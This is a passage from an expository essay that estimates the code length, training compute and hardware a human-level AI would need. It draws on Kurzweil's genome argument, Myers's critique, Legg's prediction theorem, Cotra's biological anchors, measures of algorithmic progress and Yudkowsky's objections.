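Turing compared the structure of the child machine to hereditary material, and Kurzweil later estimated how much of that material there is. Myers, in *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain*, quotes a version of the calculation from 2010:

1. The design of the brain is in the genome.
2. The genome has about 3 billion base pairs. Each is one of four possibilities, or two bits, which makes 6 billion bits, or roughly 800 million bytes.
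3. Much of this is repetitive, and lossless compression reduces it to about 50 million bytes.
4. About half of that concerns the brain, which leaves 25 million bytes, or a million lines of code.

Turing's sixty programmers could write 25 million bytes in about nine years. The neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski agreed that a million lines might be enough to simulate the brain. Kurzweil's figure has varied. In 2002 he put it at 12 million bytes.

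The compression step is doubtful. The machine-learning researcher Sohl-Dickstein, in *Advice for a (young) investigator*, says that the genome compresses only to 700 megabytes, of which at most a few hundred are relevant. Kurzweil's example of repetition was Alu, a sequence of about 300 letters that by his count occurs 300,000 times. Those copies make up only 3% of the genome, but more than 90% of it would have to be redundant for it to compress to 50 million bytes.

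But the program only has to build a brain, so the compression doesn't have to be lossless. The program can leave out any DNA that has no effect on the organism, even if that DNA compresses badly. If a tenth of the genome has an effect, 80 million bytes remain, close to Kurzweil's figure before he halved it.

Moravec had made a similar argument without any compression. He noted that an insect has about a hundred thousand neurons and a genome of a few hundred million bits, enough to specify each neuron's connections. Identifying one neuron among 100,000 takes 17 bits, so 300 million bits could list about 180 connections for every neuron. The human brain has about 10^11 neurons, so identifying one takes 37 bits, and listing the brain's 10^14 connections would take about 600,000 times as many bits as the human genome contains.

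The human genome therefore can't contain a wiring list. Moravec inferred that the brain starts out as largely regular structures, which learning then trims into shape. He saw robot programs also come to rely on learning as they grew. Programmers wrote programs of a few hundred thousand bytes by hand, but once programs reached tens of millions of bytes, most of their content came from examples.

### Whether the genome contains the design

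P. Z. Myers, a biologist at the University of Minnesota, Morris, rejected the first step of Kurzweil's argument. A genome specifies proteins and the conditions under which cells make them. The proteins act only inside cells, and the cells form a brain only by interacting with one another in a growing body. One of his examples is RHEB, a brain protein of 184 amino acids. He estimated that Kurzweil's method would reduce it to about 12 bytes. RHEB's function depends on several other proteins, and biologists had to discover this by experiment.

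In Myers's view, the genome is only data, and the program is the whole process of development. Getting a brain from the genome would require simulating that process, beginning with how proteins fold, which nobody could predict in 2010. DeepMind's AlphaFold has since largely solved this problem for single proteins, but knowing a protein's shape isn't enough to determine everything it does in a cell.

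Kurzweil replied that he had never proposed to decode the brain from the genome. He was answering people who thought a comparable system would take trillions of lines of code. He added that the cerebellum repeats one module of four types of neurons about ten billion times, and that the cortex repeats a more complex module about a billion times. A commentary at The NESS (2010) points out that both men accept that reverse-engineering the brain requires examining it. They still disagree about whether the size of the genome limits the brain's complexity.

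Myers (2010), in *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain*, argued that the size of the genome does not limit the complexity of the brain, because a small genome can start a process in which later interactions add information. Similarly, the number of transistors in an Intel processor does not show that the operating systems and games it runs are simple. He also objected that every neuron in the cortex is unique, even among those of the same type, and that the genome doesn't specify the differences.

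Myers is right about information that comes from outside, such as the software that programmers supply in his processor example. The brain's equivalent is what a person learns, which description length excludes by definition. Interactions inside the process don't need a long program. For example, a short program can print the first billion digits of π, so their Kolmogorov complexity is no greater than that program's length, however patternless they look. If the aim is to build some human-level brain rather than to copy a particular one, chance differences between neurons don't need a long program either, because a program can draw random numbers.

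His point about development is stronger. DNA is a set of instructions for a cell, so a computer that followed them would also need a description of the egg cell and the laws of chemistry. That may not add many bits, but the program would have to simulate a growing body molecule by molecule, which would take an impractical amount of computation. The genome argument therefore gives a plausible ceiling on description length but doesn't show that a million lines of code would run at a useful speed. A practical program might be longer, because it must spell out things that chemistry does without instructions, or shorter, because it doesn't need to keep cells alive.

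### Instincts and the "genomic bottleneck"

Animals can do much without being taught, which Turing's image of a nearly empty notebook leaves out. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, points out that colts walk within hours of birth and newborn spiders are ready to hunt. Deer mice dig burrows in the style of their own species even when foster mothers of another species raise them. Because learning takes time, an animal that functions well at birth is more likely to survive its first month.

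Zador concludes that much of the genome's contribution is a set of rules for wiring the brain, because the full wiring diagram would not fit in the genome. He calls this limit the "genomic bottleneck". The rules often provide a framework that experience fills in. For example, place cells are neurons that fire when an animal is in a particular spot. Rat pups have them the first time they explore outside the nest, but the spot each cell represents depends on the surroundings and has to be learned.

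Koulakov and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, tried the idea on artificial neural networks by compressing a network's table of connection strengths into a much smaller artificial "genome". The network they rebuilt from this genome performed well without further training. They note that simple growth rules can produce repeated modules, such as those in the visual cortex, but not a spider's ability to build a web or a rat's fear of the smell of foxes. This weakens Kurzweil's argument from repetition, because each instinct needs its own instructions, whereas a billion copies of a module take little more space to describe than one.

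According to *Complex computation from developmental priors* (2023), how real brains develop from such a compact code is still a mystery. It is also unclear how many of the instincts a human-level AI would need. A machine that only does intellectual work would not need hunger, but it might need whatever helps children learn from so little data. Zador mentions a system for answering questions about images that needed more than 10^7 labelled examples. A child asking one question every second, day and night, would take nearly four months to get that many.

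### Legg's theorem

A mathematical result about predicting the next digit in a sequence of 0s and 1s seems to point towards long programs instead. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff described an ideal method, which combines the predictions of every program that could have produced the digits so far, halving a program's weight for every extra bit of length. The method is short to state, and *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020) explains that its total prediction error is limited for any computable source of data. But no computer can carry it out exactly, for much the same reason that none can calculate Kolmogorov complexity.

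*Solomonoff induction* (2026) defines a universal predictor as one that eventually predicts every computable pattern correctly. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, Legg (2006) asked whether a short program that computers can run might come close by learning at least all the simple sequences. He allowed the program unlimited time, memory and data, and counted a sequence as learned if the program eventually stopped making mistakes on it.

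He proved that a predictor p that can learn every sequence of complexity up to n must itself have a complexity of at least about n:

K(p) > n − c

where c is a constant that depends on neither p nor n. The proof constructs a sequence that defeats the predictor:

1. Run p, and at each step write down the opposite of what it predicts. It is wrong about every digit of the resulting sequence.
2. The program that writes this sequence consists of p and a few fixed instructions, so the sequence is at most slightly more complex than p.
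3. Since p can learn every sequence of complexity up to n, this one must have a complexity above n. So p can't be much simpler than n.

Legg also showed that a predictor only slightly longer than n bits is enough. But once n passes a limit that he put at around 1,000 bits, no consistent formal system can prove that any particular predictor has this power. He concluded that work on very general prediction algorithms must at some point become mainly experimental.

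The theorem applies only to predictors that can learn every sequence up to a given complexity. It therefore doesn't show that AI must become more complicated as it improves, although a commenter on an online forum has cited it as showing this. People can't learn every such sequence. If the brain's predictions are computable, the same construction gives, for any particular person, a sequence that the person would predict wrongly at every step.

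Simple predictors can also learn some very complex sequences. For example, a program that looks for repeating blocks can learn to predict a sequence that repeats the same million random digits after seeing them a few times. The program doesn't need to contain the digits because it learns them from the data.

Legg's paper also limits what the theorem means in practice. He showed that one short predictor can learn every sequence for which, from some point on, a program can produce the first n digits in fewer than 2^n steps. By the 300th digit, 2^n is about 10^90, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. No real machine could therefore keep generating a sequence that requires a long predictor. The short predictor would itself take impossibly long to run, so a practical one may have to be longer. The theorem doesn't establish how much longer, and it sets no minimum length for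 a human-level program.

### Counting missing ideas

Another way to measure the program is to count the ideas that researchers still have to discover. In a 2015 conversation with Katja Grace and another interviewer, the cognitive scientist Joscha Bach estimated that between 12 and 200 "regularities like backpropagation" remained to be found. Backpropagation is the standard method for working out how to change each connection in a neural network to reduce its errors. Grace (2016) published Connor Flexman's summary of the conversation, *Joscha Bach on remaining steps to human-level AI*, after checking with Bach that it wasn't badly out of date.

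The summary bases the range on "known unknowns and genome complexity", so the count partly depends on the genome argument and can't independently support it. It is also unclear how much counts as one idea. A programmer can write basic backpropagation in about a kilobyte. At that size, 200 ideas would take up 200 kilobytes, less than 1% of Kurzweil's 25 million bytes. Either the missing ideas are much bigger than backpropagation, or most of the brain's share of the genome is some other kind of detail. Bach's other views fit the second possibility, since he thinks most of the interesting features of the human mind and its motivation come from our primate heritage.

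### Code and learned weights

Language models allow a direct comparison between the size of the program before learning and the size of what it learns. Andrej Karpathy's nanoGPT, a public program for training GPT-2-type models, has about 300 lines that define the network and another 300 that train it, or roughly 30 kilobytes in all. The trained weights of GPT-2 XL take up 3.1 gigabytes, about 100,000 times as much. GPT-2 also uses a list of word pieces that is several hundred kilobytes long, but a program can derive that list from text.

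| Item | Bytes | Includes what the system learns? |
|---|---|---|
| nanoGPT's code | 3 × 10^4 | No |
| Brain's share of the genome (Kurzweil) | 2.5 × 10^7 | No |
| Program for the imitation game (Turing) | 1.25 × 10^8 | Yes |
| Whole genome, uncompressed | 8 × 10^8 | No |
| GPT-2 XL's weights, at 16 bits each | 3.1 × 10^9 | Yes |
| GPT-3's weights, at 32 bits each | 7 × 10^11 | Yes |

The 30-kilobyte figure is somewhat low. nanoGPT relies on a large software library for its arithmetic, though Karpathy has also written a version of the training code in about 1,000 lines of C without such a library. Companies that train the largest models use far more code, much of it for preparing data and coordinating thousands of chips. Some of the design also comes from the training text they choose and the ratings of the model's answers they collect from people, instead of from the code.

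To the extent that models trained this way match people's abilities, their code is a second working example, and it may set a much lower ceiling on the program's length than the genome does. But a language model reads far more text than any child hears, so some of the genome's extra megabytes may let a child learn from less experience.

The program looks short enough to write under either ceiling. At a thousand binary digits a day, Turing could have written nanoGPT's 600 lines (30 kilobytes) in 240 days, but researchers needed decades to find out what those lines should contain.

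## What it costs to find or train the program

Nobody can say how many more ideas a human-level program needs or how long each will take to find. Forecasters have tried to get round this by treating discovery as a search, so that they can express its difficulty as a number of FLOP. A search tries candidates, scores them and keeps the better ones. With enough computing power, a crude search might make up for insights that researchers lack.

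Evolution and childhood learning are two searches that have already produced human-level minds. Evolution took several hundred million years to produce the brain's design, and rough estimates put the computation involved at 10^41 FLOP. A child's brain then learns for two or three decades, which takes roughly 10^24 FLOP. Training a human-level AI would take about the lower amount if machine learning is about as efficient as a child, and about the higher amount if it is no better than natural selection.

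### One lifetime of learning

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, allows a person about a billion seconds, or 32 years, to grow from an infant to peak productivity:

10^15 FLOP/s × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 FLOP

Ten thousand V100s running at full speed could do this much arithmetic in 12 days. In 2019 DeepMind used about a tenth as much to train AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft II.

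Bayesian Investor's *Moore's Law and AGI Timelines* (2017) gives a reason to doubt that a machine could learn faster than a child. Infants get plenty of data about walking, throwing and how objects persist out of sight, and evolution should have favoured those who learned such things quickly. They still take years, so the limit may be the processing itself, some of which seems to happen during sleep, when the brain replays its experiences. But the body's growth may also limit how fast they learn. The post predicts that developers will have to "raise" many systems before they get a good one, which would multiply the training required.

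Cotra also thinks a machine would need more than 10^24 FLOP. GPT-3's training text would take a person about 100 lifetimes to read, and AlphaStar's training amounted to 10,000 lifetimes of play. Babies may start with expectations about faces, objects and language that a machine would have to learn. Christiano briefly compared human technologies with their natural counterparts and found that the human versions tended to cost 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to manufacture. Cotra settled, somewhat arbitrarily, on a thousandfold increase, to 10^27 FLOP.

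### Rerunning evolution

Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, estimated what it would take to repeat evolution on a computer. They counted only nervous systems, since an engineer doesn't need to reinvent the cell:

1. About 10^19 insects are alive at any time. With as many neurons each as a fruit fly (10^5), they have 10^24 neurons, and other animals might raise the total to 10^25.
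2. Simulating one neuron takes between about 1 FLOP/s, if the model treats neurons in groups, and about 10^10 FLOP/s, if it divides each neuron into many detailed compartments.
3. To fit a billion years of evolution into one year, the computer must run a billion times faster than life.

Multiplying these gives 10^34 to 10^44 FLOP/s, sustained for a year. Shulman and Bostrom report 10^31 as the low end, but their own inputs imply a figure a thousand times higher. A year has about 3 × 10^7 seconds, so the corrected total is 3 × 10^41 to 3 × 10^51 FLOP.

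The K computer, the fastest supercomputer of the time, could perform 10^16 FLOP/s. Ordinary computers were taking 6.7 years to improve tenfold. A century at that rate would add 15 orders of magnitude and reach 10^31 FLOP/s, which would still be a thousand times too slow.

Cotra got 10^41 FLOP in a similar way. She assumed that our average ancestor since the first neurons was about as simple as a nematode worm, with a brain that ran at 10^4 FLOP/s, and that 10^21 such animals were alive at any time. Together they performed 10^25 FLOP every second for about 10^16 seconds.

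Engineers could probably do much better than this. Evolution was not directed at intelligence. Much of the selection went into other things, such as the contest between immune systems and parasites, and mutations that had always been lethal kept recurring. Shulman and Bostrom think that avoiding such waste could reduce the computation needed by 5, 10 or even 25 orders of magnitude, but say they have no good basis for choosing among these figures. However, neither estimate includes the computation needed to simulate bodies or a world for the animals to live in. That could be small if abstract puzzles are enough to select for intelligence, but impossibly large if the simulation has to reproduce nature in microscopic detail.

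### A success that observers were bound to see

Evolution gives an upper bound on the compute needed only if a second run would probably succeed too, and its success on Earth may have been a rare event. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that only one in 10^1000 planets with life ever produces human-level intelligence. The inhabitants of such a planet would still find that evolution had succeeded there, just as they would if it succeeded everywhere. If the true odds were one in a million, an engineer might have to simulate a million Earths, which would raise the estimate from 10^41 to 10^47 FLOP.

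Philosophers disagree about how to reason in this situation. Under the *self-sampling assumption*, people should think of themselves as a random member of some group of observers. If the group is all evolved intelligent beings, every member comes from a planet where intelligence evolved, so our existence is no evidence about how likely that was. The *self-indication assumption* adds that our existence favours theories on which more observers exist. If intelligence evolves easily, there would be 10^1000 times as many observers as if it doesn't, which outweighs almost any evidence that it evolves rarely. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that drawing such a strong conclusion from so little observation may seem objectionable.

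Animals outside our line of descent give better evidence, because observers like us would exist whether or not those animals were clever. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses, crows and elephants evolved memory and tool use separately from us, so those abilities were probably not the improbable step. This doesn't rule out luck in the origin of neurons, which all these animals inherited, or in the last stretch to human-level intelligence, which only our lineage is known to have completed.

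### Cotra's six anchors

Cotra wrote her report for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI safety. She estimated the compute needed to train a "transformative" model, one that could raise the growth of the world economy from about 3% a year to 30%, using the methods of 2020. The lifetime and evolution figures are two of her six "biological anchors". The other four use a formula:

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

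F is the computation the model performs for each second of human experience. Cotra's central value is 10^16 FLOP, ten times her estimate for the brain. P is the number of parameters, about 3 × 10^14. K and α, estimated from existing networks, determine how many training examples the model needs. Because α is about 0.8, a model with ten times as many parameters needs about six times as many examples.

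H is the effective horizon, the amount of experience needed for one example. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, describes it as the data needed to tell whether a small change to the system made it better or worse. Feedback is immediate when a model predicts the next word, but when it runs a company, the results of a decision may take years to appear.

| Anchor | Main assumption | Median FLOP | Weight |
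|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Training takes about 1,000 times a person's learning | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized network, with examples of about 32 seconds | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the genome has bytes, with examples of years | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | A brain-sized network, with examples of about 9 hours | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | A brain-sized network, with examples of about a year | 10^38 | 15% |
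| Evolution | Training takes as much as all ancestral brains | 10^41 | 10% |

The remaining 10% is for the possibility that even the evolution anchor is too low.

Cotra considered the horizon her largest source of uncertainty. A model might learn most of what it needs from short examples and apply it to long projects, or it might need direct practice at learning a new skill over months, an ability that evolution could select for only about once per generation. She illustrates the difference with timescales from one second to 32 years, each ten times as long as the last. If 80% of the data goes to the shortest timescale, 80% of the rest to the next, and so on, the average example lasts 15 minutes. If each share is 20% instead, the average is 4.4 years, and training takes about 150,000 times as much compute.

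The genome anchor is based on the idea that evolution searched over compact genomes rather than whole brains. Cotra doubted that researchers could soon design such a compact network, because each of its 750 million parameters would have to be used in millions of operations per step, compared with 1 to 100 in existing networks. She also tested the idea on mice, whose genome is about the same size as ours. If it were right, about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, or $2 million, should have been enough to train a small model to learn new video games as people do, but no such model existed.

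AlphaStar cost about $1 million to train, and companies could easily have spent a thousand times more if that were enough for transformative AI. Cotra therefore adjusted the lifetime anchor, ruling out anything below 10^23 FLOP and reducing the probability of anything up to 10^27. This raised the anchor's median from 10^27 to 10^28. In *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"*, Byrnes argues that the anchor deserves more weight. He says Cotra's objections concern networks like those of 2020 and wouldn't apply to a system that learns the way the brain does.

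Cotra then assumed that better algorithms would reduce the compute requirements over time. The requirements halved every two years for the medium-horizon, long-horizon and evolution anchors, every three years for the short-horizon and genome anchors, and every three and a half years for the lifetime anchor. She capped the total improvement at between 100-fold and 100,000-fold. After she added forecasts of chip prices and spending, her model gave a 10% chance that the necessary compute would be affordable by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*.

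### How researchers measure algorithmic progress

Researchers measure progress in algorithms separately from progress in hardware by fixing a score on some test and comparing how much training compute it took to reach it in different years. Cotra relied mainly on a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI, who retrained well-known image-recognition networks until each matched AlexNet, the best network of 2012. A network from 2019 needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet had, which means the compute required halved about every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI, since researchers can't tune their methods directly to a goal that nobody has reached. She wrote that she had spent less time on this part of the model than on any other.

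Language models seem to have improved faster. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) analysed more than 200 results published between 2012 and 2023. It estimated that the compute needed to predict text with a given accuracy halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14. Hernandez and Brown retrained the old models, whereas Ho and colleagues fitted a statistical model to published scores. Training runs were growing while the algorithms improved, so the two effects are hard to separate.

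In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which inventions were responsible for the 22,000-fold gain in training efficiency that earlier work implied between 2012 and 2023. They trained small models with and without the main improvements of the period, which accounted for less than a tenfold gain. Other improvements described in the literature added less than another factor of ten, leaving a gap of more than 200-fold.

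Gundlach and colleagues found most of the missing gain by repeating the comparison at different scales. The advantage of transformers over the older LSTM networks grows with compute. For illustration, if an old method needs C^1.2 units of compute to match a new one that uses C units, the new method is about 16 times as efficient at a million units and 250 times at a trillion. By extrapolating such differences to the largest models, they could account for a 6,930-fold gain, most of it from the switch to transformers.

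A halving time of eight months therefore doesn't apply to every developer, since those who train small models have gained far less than those who train the largest ones. If training runs stopped growing, some of the measured progress would probably stop too. The largest single improvement, the transformer, dates from 2017, so Cotra's 2020 methods already included it.

### Training runs since 2020

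Epoch AI estimated that xAI used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train Grok 4, released in July 2025. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) cites Epoch figures for the growth in compute used by the largest training runs, which is 3.6-fold a year. At that rate, the largest runs of late 2026 would use about 3 × 10^27 FLOP. That is the compute of about 3,000 human lifetimes, but less than a thousandth of the short-horizon median.

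The anchors, however, assume 2020 methods, so a comparison has to adjust later runs for better algorithms. If algorithms improve 1.3-fold a year, roughly Cotra's assumption, each FLOP in 2026 is equivalent to about five in 2020, and the 2026 figure becomes 1.4 × 10^28, just above the lifetime median. At the 3-fold annual improvement in the Epoch figures, each FLOP is equivalent to about 700, and the total becomes 2 × 10^30, which is a fifth of the short-horizon median and about 1/15,000 of the medium-horizon median.

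According to Astral Codex Ten, Cotra came close on spending and chip prices but badly underestimated algorithmic progress. In 2023 Tom Davidson updated her model to include the effect of AI on AI research, and his version gave a median date of 2043. Using Epoch's growth rates in Davidson's model moves that date to 2030.

Astral Codex Ten argues that experience has ruled out the short-horizon anchor, because models can already do most tasks that take people seconds, and many that take hours, without being transformative. But the tasks a model can complete may differ in length from its training examples. If models that learned mostly by predicting the next word can do hours of work, that is some evidence that skills carry over from short examples to long tasks, as the short-horizon anchor assumes. The evidence is limited because developers now also train models directly on longer tasks.

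### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, rejected the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). He argued that brains and AI systems use computation in different ways, so the amount one needs is weak evidence of the amount the other needs. As an analogy, he pointed out that nobody would predict that human-level AI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, the power the brain uses. He thought Moravec's forecast had failed because people can build a computer as fast as the brain without knowing how to use that speed. Cotra had added the compute needed for training, but he argued that the first successful system might not have anything like the parameters, horizons or number of examples she assumed.

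Yudkowsky also objected to treating better algorithms as just a reduction in the compute required. If requirements halve every two or three years, researchers from before deep learning should have been able to match 2021 results with about 50 times the compute. He doubted they could have, because they lacked the methods. Gundlach and colleagues' result partly supports him, because an old method can fall so far behind at large scales that no affordable amount of compute makes up the difference.

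Cotra's defenders replied that the anchors are meant as a soft upper limit. If an expensive method would work, somebody will have built transformative AI by the time that method becomes affordable, using either it or a cheaper one. New inventions would only bring the date forward. Yudkowsky answered that this assumes the expensive method works. He suspected that a GPT model scaled up to the size of a brain would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3, at roughly the level he expected of GPT-4.

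So far scaling has gone better than Yudkowsky expected. Grok 4's training used over a thousand times as much compute as GPT-3's, and the best models have kept improving, though partly because of new training methods. Astral Codex Ten finds that the kind of paradigm change Yudkowsky had in mind has not happened, but that he was right to expect AI sooner than 2050. He had reasoned that either deep learning would succeed early or researchers would replace it with something better.

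Yudkowsky offered a rough estimate of his own, with some embarrassment. According to Astral Codex Ten, he placed the compute needed for training somewhere between that of evolution, which succeeds by blind chance, and that of childhood, in which an intelligent learner gets as much as possible out of its experience. He expected new methods to move AI towards the childhood end. The range covers 17 orders of magnitude, so it is compatible with almost any date for human-level AI.

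### Why people are so cheap to train

In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes points out that raising a newborn to be a competent 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times as much brain computation as one year of the engineer's work. He finds this puzzling because Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy had suggested a ratio of several hundred million for AI, apparently by extrapolating from language models.

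GPT-3's ratio of training compute to the compute for a year of running was much lower. Reading its training text at about three tokens per second would take 3,000 years, and training on a token takes about three times as much compute as running the model on one, so the ratio is about 10,000. The ratio rises for larger models because they need more training examples, while the running time stays fixed at one year. In Cotra's model, a year of running at 10^16 FLOP/s takes 3 × 10^23 FLOP. Her median estimate of training compute is 30 million times that for short horizons and 100 billion times for medium horizons, and Karnofsky's figure falls in between.

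One explanation, which Byrnes attributes to Carl Shulman, is that people don't live long enough to fully train a brain as large as theirs. By the rule of thumb for language models, a network with 10^14 parameters should train on 2 × 10^15 tokens, which would take a person about 20 million years to read. Early humans could not live that long, so the brains that evolved are undertrained for their size. Byrnes thinks there is some truth in this but doubts that it explains most of the gap. He thinks the brain's memory capacity is smaller than this explanation requires, and people's skills often level off well within a lifetime. He also sees little reason to expect a rule about transformers to hold for the cortex.

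The figure of 20 may also leave out most of the training. If evolution built much knowledge into the brain, childhood only finishes a process that began hundreds of millions of years earlier. Byrnes mostly rejects this as well. He thinks a small team of programmers could work out the innate part of human intelligence by trial and error.

Byrnes says he has no great answer except that different algorithms are different. Economics may also play a part. Educating a person produces one worker, but a developer can run millions of copies of a trained model, so spending much more on training is worthwhile if it makes each copy slightly better or cheaper to run.

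Byrnes thinks one RTX 4090 can probably run a human-level system. If so, and if training can be split efficiently across cards, a ratio of 20 means that 20 cards could train the system in a year. With a ratio of 300 million, training it in a year would take 300 million cards.

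## How one requirement can be traded for another

A program can often save one resource by using more of another. Izhikevich used more computation to save memory when he regenerated his simulated brain's anatomy at every time step instead of storing it. A language model's KV cache does the reverse, using memory to avoid repeating computation. An estimate of any one requirement therefore depends on the program's design, and a different design might need far less of that resource and far more of another.

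### A conversation stored in a table

A lookup table holds ready-made answers. *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?* (2021) points out that someone who knows a result by heart is using a small one. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that could hold an hour's typed conversation this way. Its makers write down a sensible reply to everything a judge could type, then a reply to everything the judge could type next, and so on until they have covered the full hour of conversation, so the machine only has to look up each reply.

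McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, estimated the size of the table. He let the judge type up to 85 words at a time, mostly from a list of 10,000 common ones, which allows about 3.3 × 10^367 different inputs. The observable universe has a volume of about 2 × 10^185 cubic Planck lengths (a Planck length is about 10^-35 metres), so the replies to the judge's first remark would not fit in it even if each took up one cubic Planck length. Fifty exchanges need about 10^18,400 entries, though McDermott gives the figure as 10^17,500.

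Each further exchange multiplies the size of the table by 3.3 × 10^367 but adds only one more lookup. Latency would also be too high, because most of the table would be too far away for light to bring back a reply within the hour. Somebody must also work out all the replies in advance. McDermott argues that a program that models a mind could generate the table automatically. The machine would then do less computation during the conversation only because its makers had done vastly more beforehand.

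Small additions to the program can shrink the table. If the judge gives a name and asks for it later, a pure table needs a separate branch for every possible name, while a program with a storage slot for the name needs only one. McDermott thinks a few such tricks would barely reduce the table's size. To shrink it to a practical size, programmers would have to solve the hard problems of AI, such as how to represent knowledge and follow a conversation from topic to topic.

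The computer scientist Scott Aaronson used the lookup table in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) to show that a machine that talks like a person is possible in principle, since a conversation of limited length needs only a finite table. He then asked whether any program could be much more efficient than the table. Perhaps every such program needs time, memory or code that grows exponentially with the length of the conversation, in which case no real computer could match the brain. Aaronson knew of no compelling evidence for this, and if the brain is itself an efficient computer, it is a counterexample. The mathematician Gil Kalai suggested to him that an efficient program may exist but take exponential resources to find.

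### Trying every program

A tiny program could in principle make up for its lack of knowledge with computation. Hutter's AIXI, a theoretical agent, extends Solomonoff's method from prediction to action. It weighs every possible program, then chooses the action with the best expected result. Its definition fits in a line or two of mathematics, but again no computer can carry it out exactly.

A limited version considers only programs of up to l bits and runs each one for at most t steps, so each decision takes about t × 2^l steps. If a useful program is as long as nanoGPT's code, which is 30 kilobytes, then l is 240,000 and 2^l is about 10^72,000, far more than the number of entries in McDermott's table.

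Practical searches need less computation because they build on partial success. Aaronson illustrates the difference with the old image of a tornado assembling an aircraft from junkyard parts. The expected number of tornadoes needed grows exponentially with the number of parts. Simulated evolution, which keeps the improvements it finds, often solves problems in a number of steps that grows only as a power of the number of variables. Training a neural network also works by small improvements. But a search can improve in this way only if it can detect when one poor program is slightly better than another.

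### A human-level mind on a 286

In a 2021 discussion between the AI researchers Ngo and Yudkowsky, Ngo asked what better algorithms could achieve on existing hardware. Yudkowsky answered that a superintelligence could probably run a human-equivalent mind at human speed on a 286, an Intel chip from 1982. He said he also wouldn't be surprised if human researchers eventually managed it on a home computer from 1995, though getting close might take them a hundred years or a thousand.

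Byrnes mentions the objection that seeing in real time requires at least a few operations on every pixel of every frame. A 286 running at 12.5 million clock ticks per second takes about 13 ticks to multiply two numbers and 7 to add them. A simple filter with nine multiplications and nine additions per pixel therefore takes 180 ticks, or 14.4 microseconds. Filtering a small grey image of 320 by 240 pixels would take 1.1 seconds, so a ball thrown across a room would probably land before the machine had finished the first frame.

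A cleverer program could start by checking one pixel in 16, which takes 0.07 seconds, and then examine only the area around the ball. Human eyes also save work this way by seeing sharply only in a small area at the centre of the view. The vision objection therefore rules out a simple program on a 286, but not necessarily every program.

The memory limit is harder to overcome. A 286 can address only 16 megabytes, and Byrnes suspects that a human-level mind needs to store more knowledge than that. He also thinks the chip is too slow to work out the missing knowledge as needed. Mollica and Piantadosi's estimate of 1.5 megabytes for a language would fit, but Landauer's estimate of 370 megabytes for a lifetime's memories is about 23 times the limit.

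Chess is one field where researchers can measure how much less hardware a task needs when the software improves. According to *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), a modern chess program stays at Kasparov's level on a computer with as little as 68 MIPS, about the speed of a good home computer of the mid-1990s. Moravec rated Deep Blue as equivalent to 3 million MIPS, about 44,000 times as much. The paper's own estimate of the largest gain is smaller, at two to three orders of magnitude, or slightly more than ten years of hardware progress. The gain shrinks on the slowest machines, because they can do so little that the choice of program hardly matters. Chess is also a narrow task, so the result is weak evidence of how much software improvements would reduce the hardware needed for general intelligence.

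Sometimes a longer program saves computation. Byrnes gives the example of software that imitates the Super Nintendo, a games console from 1990 whose processor ran at about 3 megahertz. A programmer who wanted a perfect imitation struggled to run it at full speed on a 3-gigahertz PC. In the 1990s, less exact imitations had run well on 25-megahertz PCs, whose clocks were 120 times slower, but they generally needed patches for particular games.

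Developers can also do the opposite and use extra hardware to make up for a missing idea. Byrnes thinks this is the most likely way his estimate could be too low by a factor of a thousand or more. Researchers might build a human-level system by brute force without discovering some principle that the brain uses to save computation.

### Counting graphics cards

The RTX 4090 shows how these trades change the amount of hardware. The earlier calculation for a model with 10^14 synapses covered only arithmetic and memory bandwidth. If the model stores one byte per synapse, reads each about once a second and does one operation per reading, the full count is:

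- Arithmetic: 10^14 FLOP/s ÷ 8.3 × 10^13 = 1.2 cards
- Memory bandwidth: 10^14 bytes/s ÷ 10^12 = 100 cards
- Memory capacity: 10^14 bytes ÷ 2.4 × 10^10 = about 4,200 cards

Memory capacity determines how many cards are needed. With 4,200 cards, the memory channels would be busy about 2% of the time and the arithmetic hardware about 0.03%. A card can read its full 24 gigabytes about 42 times per second, so bandwidth becomes the limit only if the program has to read every synapse more often than that.

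The owner could buy fewer cards by keeping most of the synapses on solid-state drives, which hold far more data per dollar. But a fast drive reads only about 7 × 10^9 bytes per second, so a machine with a single drive would need about four hours to simulate one second of brain activity.

These counts also leave out traffic between cards. With synapses scattered at random, as in the V100 example, every card must receive about 1.9 × 10^11 bytes per second. An RTX 4090's connection to the rest of the computer carries only about 3 × 10^10 bytes per second. Handling the traffic would therefore take about six times as many cards as memory capacity alone requires, unless the program groups connected neurons on the same card.

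Byrnes first estimated that a brain has learned 10 gigabytes of information, then raised this to 100 gigabytes after correcting for memory savants. Using these estimates changes the result completely. In this table, compute stays at 10^14 FLOP/s and the program is assumed to read all the information once a second.

| Data stored | Cards for arithmetic | Cards for bandwidth | Cards for capacity | Binding requirement |
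|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 terabytes | 1.2 | 100 | 4,200 | Capacity |
| 100 gigabytes | 1.2 | 0.1 | 4.2 | Capacity |
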